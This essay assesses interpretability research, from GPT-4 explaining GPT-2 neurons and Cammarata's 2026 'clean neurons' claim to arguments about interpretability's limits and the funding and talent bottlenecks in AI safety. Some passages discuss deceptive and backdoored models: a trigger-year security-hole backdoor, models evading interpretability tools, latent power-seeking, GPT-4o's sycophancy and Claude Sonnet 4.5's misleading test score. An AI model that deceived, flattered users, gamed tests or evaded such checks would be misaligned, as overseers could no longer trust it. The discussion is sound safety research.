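GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. One person spending a minute on each would need about two and a half working years, and many neurons take much longer than a minute. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how the company gave the job to GPT-4. Nick Cammarata had the initial idea, according to the technical paper of the same name by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023).

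The procedure had three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 read passages in which the neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. The Decoder, a news site, gives the example of a neuron that responds to "movies, characters, and entertainment".
2. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text.
3. A program compared the guesses with the real activations. The score was essentially their correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

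Suppose a neuron responds to "stop", but only after "don't", and GPT-4 explains it as "the word stop". With invented activations, the comparison might look like this:

| Token | Please | stop | Don't | stop | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.61, so the explanation accounts for about 37% of the variation (0.61 squared). But if the test text had been only "Don't stop now", the same explanation would have scored a perfect 1. The research group EleutherAI criticises the method for this bias towards broad explanations. Leo Gao, who worked on the 2023 project, had found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first on the team to notice that the explanations were too broad.

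GPT-4's explanations accounted for more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%), according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. This corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.71. Just over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI found most of those not very interesting.

Even the highest-scoring explanations were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of explanations that GPT-4 scored highest. When an explanation implied that the neuron would be active, it was right only 64% of the time. The study also intervened on neurons to test whether they carried the concept in the explanation, and found little or no causal effect.

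A low score could mean that a neuron responded to several unrelated things, but it could also mean that GPT-4 had missed the one thing the neuron responded to, since GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. OpenAI also noted that some behaviour might be too complex for a short description, and that some neurons might represent a single concept for which people have no word. Barez and colleagues define "concept" in a way that doesn't require a human name.

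A reader of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gave the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a part of a model that tracks entropy, a measure of disorder. That part responds more when things get warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher would conclude that it has two unrelated meanings. The 1.7% therefore depended on the explainer and the scoring method as well as the neurons.

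More work per neuron did raise scores when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations, and more capable explainer models also scored higher. In a discussion of the project titled *New OpenAI Paper*, one reader predicted that machine labour could dramatically scale up interpretability, as a horde of undergraduates could in theory, but would still need a smart person to direct it.

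### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which published his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" on 15 October 2026. The essay reverses a claim in *Zoom In*, a 2020 article he co-wrote, that some neurons would not yield an understandable concept even if somebody seriously investigated them.

The standard counterexample was a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen its example images hundreds of times. According to the extracts thezvi quotes, he then spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common, and saw that it was a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it.

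These extra cases are the best evidence for the new label, because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". The new label doesn't fit perfectly, since the older description also listed cat legs. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. He also reports finding more than a hundred neurons in the same model that each detect a pose, whether the object in that pose is a car, a dog or something else.

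People can easily fool themselves with this kind of explanation. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things, all of which Italy makes. Ball uses this to illustrate Cammarata's point, but a determined person can find something in common between almost any eight items. The label "made in Italy" would need to pass a further test, such as whether the neuron responds to Italian sunglasses but not to Japanese motorcycles.

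Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for a neuron that starts by detecting one pattern and adds related patterns during training, which can lead to further ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a network puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

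Interpretability may need less work if offshoots grow from a common root, because a researcher who finds the root can make sense of the rest and may not need a second network to separate them. Researchers could test this by following neurons through snapshots saved during training. If Cammarata is right, "iy" should appear before "diy", whereas superposition gives no reason to expect related meanings to appear in such an order.

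### From 1.7% to 70% and 90%

Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he estimates, from a random sample of 500 neurons, that about 70% have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%.

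A neuron pole is one end of a neuron's range of activity, positive or negative. Neurons in many recent language models have two such ends because each neuron multiplies two numbers:

a = σ(g) · u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the neuron's input, and σ is a function that brings negative values close to zero. When g is high, the activation a is strongly positive if u is also high and strongly negative if u is far below zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that strongly positive and strongly negative activations come from nearly perpendicular patterns of input, so they can easily have unrelated meanings.

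Counting poles therefore makes neurons look more readable. A neuron with one function at each end counts as two readable poles, even if those functions are unrelated. If 90% of poles are readable and the two ends of a neuron are independent, then 81% of neurons are readable at both ends, but each of those neurons has two main functions. The distinction hardly matters in GPT-2 XL, because the activations of its simpler neurons barely go below zero.

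Several other things changed as well:

| | 2023 | 2026, first figure | 2026, second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audit |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Modern AI tools | Modern AI tools |
| Standard | A short explanation predicts over half of the variation | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
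| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The sample of 500 neurons is large enough, since its margin of error is only about four percentage points. The change of standard is a much bigger problem, because a neuron can have one main meaning that a person recognises at once while a short phrase still predicts its activations badly. Head Topics notes that the Qwen3-32B figures depend on the thresholds used, and describes the 1.7% as the 2023 project's most generous measure. Running Cammarata's explanations of the 500 neurons through the 2023 scoring method could settle much of this fairly easily. If about 350 of the explanations each accounted for more than half of the variation in their neuron's activations, the jump from 1.7% to 70% would be real.

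Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, with a technical companion paper to follow. That paper is supposed to cover larger models such as Kimi K3, for which he reports similar results. Goodfire doesn't appear to have published the paper yet, and nobody appears to have repeated the audit.

### Enthusiasm and objections

Some of the most excited reactions came from OpenAI staff. Ball wrote that 15 October might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, and an employee known as roon thought it could turn alignment into a "normal science". In the longer essay, Ball is hopeful because researchers have complete access to a network's internals, which Olah had also stressed, and because AI agents could do much of the analysis on a huge scale. Ball also warns that Cammarata may well be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

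Evžen Wybitul, quoted by thezvi, noticed that people at OpenAI from outside interpretability were treating the essay as the second coming of Christ, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, were calling it fine. Gao's muted reaction matters because Gao worked on the 2023 project and still defends the ambitious programme that the essay would help most.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The definition matters for the "iy" neuron, which Cammarata counts as having one job with offshoots. Anyone who wants to predict when it will fire still has to know about both the spelling and the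 phrase.

Cammarata argues in the essay that a neuron with two or three grouped meanings should count as one neuron, because the meanings are similar within the network. He adds that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who may have bad tools or a bad explanation. The entropy example shows that this can be true, but the possibility also makes his view hard to refute, since he can always tell a critic who sees two meanings to look harder. An audit needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop looking and count a neuron as mixed.

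Nanda also worries that researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without getting the complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion possible pairs, so labelling each neuron separately leaves their combinations almost entirely unchecked. The 2–4% of poles that Cammarata doesn't understand could also include something dangerous, since in a model with a million poles that would be 20,000 to 40,000 of them.

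Cammarata argues that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. He suspects that deception, for example, is made of smaller building blocks that researchers would miss if they searched for a single "deception" neuron. This is a sensible reason to try to map the whole network, but it isn't evidence that anyone could finish doing so.

Labels also give little information about how a neuron affects the rest of the model. OpenAI made this point in 2023 with a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be making the model capitalise the next word or could be counting sentences. Cammarata seems to agree, since he now thinks of neurons as "control flow" and asks what each one lets through and keeps out. On that view, even a perfect list of what activates each neuron would be only part of an explanation.

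Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, responded with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. Thezvi reads him as only slightly less pessimistic than before. In *AI #191*, Thezvi's own estimate of the problem's difficulty fell substantially.

### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Like Cammarata, Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons. In January 2026 they had already found that a model's computations can be described with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*).

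The closest thing to an independent check is a paper by Shabalin and Piotrowski, of Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It compares neurons with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer does to its input. Across 13 transcoders, roughly half of the feature activity in late layers came from features that closely matched a single neuron. These were also the features that kept reappearing when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. So part of the large amount of compute used to train transcoders went to rediscovering neurons the model already had.

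Their results on readability support both sides. They tested how easily one can tell the passages that activate one unit from those that activate others. When they used only each neuron's strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. With passages from the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse, and a neuron's passages often fell into several coherent clusters. Cammarata's "one main job" may describe a neuron's strong responses well but its weaker ones poorly. Anyone monitoring neurons for safety would need to know how much the weaker responses matter.

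Neurons were also worse at very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, a newer model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. This fits Cammarata's claim that bigger models have narrower neurons, although OpenAI's method had worked less well on larger models in 2023.

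### What the labour added

Machine labour played no obvious part in the V-shape reading. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he spotted it in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. Those hours may have helped, but many people had looked at the same images without asking what they had in common. More labour spent listing the neuron's meanings would probably have added to the list without showing what the images shared.

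Some neurons do require tools to interpret. Cammarata found one in a frontier model that mostly fired on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali, and he thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of inputs. The decoded addresses turned out to contain "pr" words, and translating the Bengali suggested the same pattern. An AI agent can decode and translate in seconds, whereas a researcher working by hand might have given up. Agents also make it possible to check hundreds of neurons instead of a few striking ones, which is how the 70% and 90% figures were obtained.

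More labour can also go into testing neurons under the old hypothesis, that many of them have several distinct meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from that assumption and uses several cooperating agents to explain neurons. A useful experiment would give the same agents the same neurons twice, once with instructions to list separate meanings and once with instructions to find a single one, and compare how well the explanations predict activations on new text. Repeating this with GPT-4 would show how much of the improvement comes from better models. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% came from labour, better tools, the new hypothesis or the looser standard, so we can't use it to estimate how much more understanding extra effort would bring.

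Cammarata suggests that studying neurons directly, at enormous scale, might be most of what interpretability needs. He calls this idea highly speculative and compares it with deep learning, where "the simple thing at absurd scale beats the clever one".

Cost isn't the main obstacle. If an agent used $1 of compute per neuron (an invented figure), ten million neurons would cost $10 million, less than the rough $14 million estimate for training autoencoders on every layer of a 70-billion-parameter model. Neurons also don't depend on the random initialization of a second network, as an autoencoder's features do.

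The quality of the explanations is a bigger problem. Interpretability lacks a reliable automatic score, which weakens the comparison with deep learning just as it weakens Eric Ho's comparison with computer vision. Explanations that scored well in the 2023 project were still often wrong, so a larger version with the same flaw would produce more wrong explanations.

Cammarata expects neurons to get easier to explain as more of them are explained, as in a crossword, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those around it. Returns to effort could therefore increase, at least for a while. But a vague label may fit its neighbours even when it is wrong. Agents could catch more of these mistakes by using each label to predict what will happen when they switch the neuron off, and then checking.

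## Could interpretability hit a limit that spending cannot move?

Interpretability could hit such a limit, but most arguments for one are about whether we can understand a model completely or prove that it is safe. The case for spending more fails only if further work would achieve nothing, and very few of these arguments imply that. Even if each extra year of work brings less than the year before, the money may still be well spent, particularly in a field this cheap.

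### A model may be too complex to explain briefly

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make this argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation they can hold in their heads, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing every molecule.

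*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f), then g must differ from f on at least one input, because if they matched on every input, they would be the same function and K(g) would equal K(f).

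The theorem limits interpretability less than it seems to. It guarantees only one mismatch, which could be on a nonsensical input. Nobody can compute K(f) for a real model, so it might be far below the size of the weights. Rao also shows that explaining a model's behavior on a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than explaining all of it, so a researcher who wants to know why a model refused one request doesn't have to explain its unrelated abilities.

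Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is also too strict. An explanation a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model would fill about 1,000 books. The source code of the Linux kernel is roughly as long, and although nobody could remember all of it, engineers maintain it by each knowing a part. But this works only if the parts are fairly independent, and Hendrycks and Hiscott describe neural networks as having countless weak connections between huge numbers of components.

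Potts takes the sceptical view as a reason to look for better kinds of explanation. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and Potts argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But a closed, deterministic system can still be very complicated, as chess is. An AI agent isn't really closed either, because if it looks up a recipe and follows it, the recipe partly explains what it does.

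Barez and colleagues, whose senior advisers include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have a milder doubt. They think that translating a network into concepts people understand inevitably loses information, and that it is unclear how much is lost or how much that matters. This seems about right, and it is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever have a complete and readable account of a frontier model, but not to doubt that researchers can explain particular behaviours.

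Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and call the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent". They cite a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. The maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so the maps can't have shown much about what the model had learned. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on different sentences.

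They conclude that the field should get fewer resources, but their article came out in May 2025, before companies began using evidence from inside their own models to investigate them. They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on himself. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Because this also involves reading and changing a model's internals, it counts as pragmatic interpretability, so their argument better supports moving money within interpretability than cutting it.

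### The dangerous part may be among the unexplained parts

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. Models seem to have some clean structure that researchers can interpret, along with a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he isn't sure.

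Suppose a model has a million mechanisms and researchers explain 99% of them. That leaves 10,000 unexplained, and explaining 99.99% would still leave 100. If exactly one mechanism is dangerous and equally likely to be any of the million, researchers who explain 99% have a 1% chance of missing it. But researchers tend to explain the common and tidy mechanisms first, so if the dangerous one is rare and messy, the chance that it is among the remaining 10,000 could be close to 100%.

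An explanation's average accuracy is misleading for a similar reason. One example is the model that inserted security holes only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If only one prompt in a million mentions 2024, "this model writes secure code" is correct for 99.9999% of prompts but wrong for all the prompts that matter. With a billion prompts a day, it would be wrong 1,000 times a day. In Rao's terms, the average error can never be larger than the worst error, but a tiny average doesn't limit how large the worst error can be.

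In a July 2024 note, *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?*, Chris Olah suggested that most of a model's features may be out of reach. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so Olah inferred that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder, or more than a billion. Without a breakthrough, it may be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some threshold. He thought methods orders of magnitude more efficient were possible but very uncertain.

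He also considered the rare features less important because they seldom occur. That is true for predicting text but less reassuring for safety, because someone planting a trigger in a model would choose a rare one on purpose.

One reader of Nanda's essay replied that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can build a system from only that part and run it, leaving out whatever is hiding in the other 0.1%. Another reader agreed in principle but said that no explanation so far had covered more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers had tried to explain. Leaving things out also makes models perform worse at present, as GPT-4 did with OpenAI's autoencoder.

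Nanda himself objected that the exact values in a reconstruction can carry information nobody has noticed, and that many pieces that make sense individually might do something unexpected together. But he was mainly concerned about whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all.

Even perfect interpretability tools might also miss a dangerous model, because it may have no deceptive thoughts to find yet. Evan Hubinger, quoted in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, points out that a model that would seize power given the chance need not be planning to do so now, just as a cleaning robot in a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

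The long tail is a strong reason to doubt that interpretability can prove a model safe, but a much weaker reason to stop looking, because each mechanism researchers explain leaves less of the model where a problem could go unnoticed. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much they examined. "No deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of scores" is a useful finding, but no one can know enough to report "no deception circuit" without that limit.

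### Several explanations may fit equally well

It is hard to tell when an explanation of a network is right, because nobody has the correct one to compare it with. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A person could compute XOR by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

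Many different parts of the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and any one part had several valid interpretations. The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for each. They found each algorithm in more than one place. Both passed a standard causal test perfectly, meaning that changing an intermediate value in the network had the same effect as changing the matching value in the algorithm.

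Explanations that agree on every input researchers have tried can disagree on new ones, which are often the inputs that matter for safety. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this problem from ordinary estimation error, where results vary with the random seed or the dataset. Spending more on data and compute reduces estimation error, but it helps researchers choose between two explanations that fit equally well only if they run a test for which the two predict different results.

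The problem also appears in a small but real language model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Circuit-finding software has many settings. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations, using only options that other researchers had published, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then summarized each circuit by its size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

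Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Fixing the most influential setting, the way circuits are scored, still left 59% of pairs in disagreement. The circuits did contain some information. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, they disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. But that is a poor result for evidence a company might submit to a regulator, the use Mahale had in mind. The study covers one task in one small model, so the numbers could be very different for other tasks or models.

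Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations (rules for combining elements, such as adding hours on a clock). A 2023 explanation of these networks seemed sound, but a 2024 paper called it incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and found a broader explanation that included them. This is normal scientific progress, but it took two years, and the networks were far simpler than a frontier model.

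*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) raises the more philosophical objection that the explanations in Anthropic's work on Claude depend on categories and labels that people supplied. Maps and medical diagnoses also depend on these, and a label people chose is still useful if it helps them predict what the model will do.

Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest a similar reply. Researchers could give up on a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or let them change it. This is probably enough for monitoring or repairing a model, but it can't establish that a mechanism is absent, because an equally good explanation might include it.

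If a larger budget only paid for more explanations, researchers could end up with many and no way to choose between them. Money for better tests would be more useful. Barez and colleagues suggest building tasks and small models whose mechanisms are already known, so that researchers can compare explanations with the right answer.

### Models change faster than researchers study them

In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but according to AI Frontiers, the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. If a study like this takes 18 months and a company releases a new model every six months, the model studied will be three releases old by the time the study is finished.

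New designs can also make old interpretability methods less useful. Many current models use a mixture of experts, which splits part of a layer into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Some models have 256 or more experts per layer. A researcher who changes an activation to see its effect may also change which experts the model uses in later layers, which makes it hard to tell the direct effect from the effect of the switch. Diffusion language models depart further from older designs. They write several tokens at once and refine them in rounds, while many interpretability methods look at how a model chooses the next token.

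Barez and colleagues warn that the gap will widen if capabilities keep growing faster than interpretability tools can scale. For example, training cross-layer transcoders, which follow features through a whole model, can take thousands of chip-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they call doing this for frontier models intractable. But 4,000 chip-hours at $2.50 each cost only $10,000, so a better reason for concern is how quickly the cost grows with model size.

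The problem is also much worse for detailed explanations made by hand than for simple tools such as probes, which researchers can train anew for each model at almost no cost. AI systems may be able to speed up the detailed work. Nanda's pessimism is about human researchers, and he says he can't reason well about what a huge number of highly capable AI researchers would find.

If interpretability falls behind because capabilities research moves faster, spending more on interpretability is an obvious response, and so is slowing capabilities research. The difference in speed is therefore mostly an argument for acting sooner. It would count against spending only if the returns were so low that no realistic budget could make a difference.

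More spending could make one form of this limit worse. Barez and colleagues fear an arms race with no clear end, in which better interpretability tools increase the incentive for models to become harder to interpret. Keeping some tools out of training would avoid part of this problem, but a model with information about those tools could still try to evade them.

### Cheaper methods may do the same job

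Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, from 2023, makes the broadest case against the field. Segerie claims that whatever people want to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. If DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a language model, it would far more likely have done so by prompting the model than by looking inside. Researchers could also attack models with hostile inputs, check their answers for consistency, or train small models to be deceptive and study those. Segerie acknowledges overstating some claims to start a discussion.

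Segerie's strongest criticism is of "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature for guns might help a model recognise a weapon in a photograph, which doesn't make the model dangerous. Situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably depends on ordinary features such as the date and the user's needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. Danger often comes from how parts work together, so listing the parts isn't enough to find it, just as a list of atoms isn't enough to tell whether a chemical is dangerous.

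Researchers may also understand a model without being able to control it. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, often work less well on tasks slightly different from those used to make them. They also cite a finding that AI agents investigating other models gained no clear benefit from one recent kind of tool for reading activations. And researchers who can explain how a model refuses requests still have to decide which requests it should refuse.

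Potts, who is much friendlier to the field, conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story for safety. His example was GPT-4o, which had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the sycophancy. Potts does list cases where interpretability helped people build better models, such as a 2013 method that led to a record-setting image classifier. These cases show that the field is useful for improving capabilities, but not that it makes AI safer.

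If Potts were responsible for judging whether a model was safe, he would rely on a massive amount of hostile testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, when behavioural tests start to fail. They started to fail the following month with Claude Sonnet 4.5, when researchers changed the model's activations and showed that its test score was misleading. Segerie's claim was reasonable in 2023, but it no longer holds in general.

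Nanda also sees interpretability as one safeguard among several. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses half. If the two fail independently, only 5% of dangerous models get past both, so even a poor internal check halves the number missed. But the internal check adds nothing if it fails on exactly the models that the behavioural tests miss. A safeguard that fails for different reasons can thus reduce risk more than a more accurate one that fails for the same reasons. Nanda suggests using probes that need little compute as a first layer, and running slower checks that need more compute when the probes flag something suspicious.

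Money spent on interpretability can't also be spent on hostile testing or better monitoring. Barez and colleagues advise large investors to estimate how much safety the same money would buy elsewhere, but nobody seems to have made that comparison well.

### What the arguments imply for spending

The table sorts the arguments by the strongest conclusion that the evidence for them supports.

| Conclusion | Arguments | Effect on the case for more spending |
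|---|---|---|
| More effort is wasted | The poor track record before mid-2025; the claim that other methods are always better | Would defeat it, but later results contradict both |
| Returns fall | Complexity; rare features; models that keep changing | Weakens it, by an unknown amount |
| Full assurance is out of reach | Unexplained mechanisms; several explanations that fit equally well | Defeats only promises of proof |

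People who accept the last conclusion can still favour more work. Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead", according to Wiblin's summary of an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a repost of extracts, he says he doesn't want people to conclude that they should "massively scale down our investment". He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect anything else to either.

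Falling returns are harder to judge, because they depend on the exponent *b* that links understanding to effort. Even if *b* were only 0.1, doubling the effort would increase understanding by about 7%. By a rough estimate, staff at interpretability organisations cost $37–122 million a year, so doubling the effort would add at most about $122 million a year, plus compute. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the added understanding covers. Finding more features that represent coffee shops would hardly matter, but a method that exposed one more kind of hidden behaviour could easily justify the cost.

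## What holds safety research back: money, people, computing power or ideas?

Doubling the effort on interpretability would take researchers, chips and worthwhile projects as well as money. Western AI safety donors currently seem to have more money than they can spend well, and experienced people are scarcer. Researchers outside the frontier companies also lack access to the most capable models. AI agents can do a lot of work, but they help most with research whose results are easy to check, and much of what safety researchers want to know is hard to check.

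### How a bottleneck works

A bottleneck is the input that limits output while other inputs are partly unused. As a made-up example, suppose every experiment needs one researcher and ten chips for a week.

| Researchers | Chips | Experiments a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 40 | 400 | 40 |

Suppose a lab has 20 researchers and 100 chips, and each researcher can use 10 chips. The lab is short of chips, so hiring 20 more people would achieve nothing, but another 100 chips would double its output. It would then be short of researchers, and even 1,000 chips wouldn't increase its output further.

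Real labs are more flexible, since researchers who are short of chips can run smaller experiments or choose them more carefully. A softer formula allows for this:

output = √(researchers × chips)

Doubling either the number of researchers or the number of chips now raises output by 41%, and doubling both doubles it. But a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would bring only ten times the output.

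The exponent *b*, which links understanding to effort, therefore depends on which inputs grow. In the softer formula, *b* is 0.5 if a funder adds only researchers and 1 if the funder adds chips as well. A funder who spends heavily on one input and sees little progress may conclude that more effort achieves little, when the field was only short of another input.

Absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money a field can use well in a given time. It can grow, but some of what it depends on grows slowly. A company can rent chips within weeks, but training a good research leader takes years.

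### Money and the people who give it away

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from its main donor, Good Ventures, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its staff. ChinaTalk's highest estimate for a year of Western philanthropy for AI safety is much lower, at $600 million. The two figures needn't conflict, because some AI grants may fall outside ChinaTalk's definition of safety and a grant can cover several years. If the whole $1 billion counted as one year of safety funding, the ratio of capabilities to safety spending at four frontier companies would fall from 67:1 to about 39:1, before counting safety compute.

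*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) argues that much of the money is available but needs somebody to give it away. It estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

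Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving increasingly look for a gap in the field, find someone who could lead a project to fill it, and help that person get started. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals or renewing grants, and the organisation closed an open call for proposals to make time for it.

One reader, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, doubted the shortage. The reader could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and said the other fund's temporary staff move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The author replied that a good group may still have a funding gap because it wants a wider mix of donors, recently received a grant, is waiting for a review, or would use extra money less well than Coefficient Giving requires.

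Some groups wait for funding because there are too few grantmakers to review applications, while others don't get it because they fall below the required standard. Lowering that standard would turn some of the money into research fairly quickly. There are reasons for caution, and another reader pointed to the organisation's old grant to OpenAI, which they said looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. But a funder that expects powerful AI within a few years should also consider the harm of waiting. One Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks funders have become less strict over the past year.

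Another reader divided an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which sounds manageable. A member of the organisation's staff replied that 1,400 is probably too low, and that the calculation leaves out people who would join the field if funded. This is a fair answer, but it suggests that the scarcest people may be founders, whom grantmakers have to seek out.

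Coefficient Giving's later behaviour suggests that it was short of excellent proposals. In September 2026 it put out a call, named Project Tailwind, for founders of technical safety groups. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for teams that have a strong record.

### Too many applicants and too few managers

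Applicants for AI safety jobs often hear that the field desperately needs them, and then that hundreds of others applied. One commenter on the recruitment post called the process humiliating and accused organisations of playing status games. Coefficient Giving, however, had extended its deadline because it had too few applications.

Both complaints can be true if the field has plenty of newcomers and few people to supervise them. Coefficient Giving has hired several grantmakers straight from university who directed large sums within 18 months. But the post's author says the organization can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers. If one experienced researcher can supervise four newcomers, a field with 100 such supervisors can take on 400 people, whether 500 or 5,000 apply.

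Training programmes face the same limit. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, was one of the five organisations that the sceptical reader thought could use $10 million more. That money would pay for more places, but each place also takes some of a mentor's time. Paying mentors to pause their own research would produce more researchers later but fewer results now, which is a hard choice for people who expect powerful AI soon.

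Recruiting senior people from other fields avoids some of this delay. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027. The upper figure is close to the 122 people in the September 2025 tally of interpretability organisations. Mathematicians already know how to do research, but they still need to learn which problems matter for safety, and nobody knows yet how many of those problems mathematics can solve.

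### When money would run short

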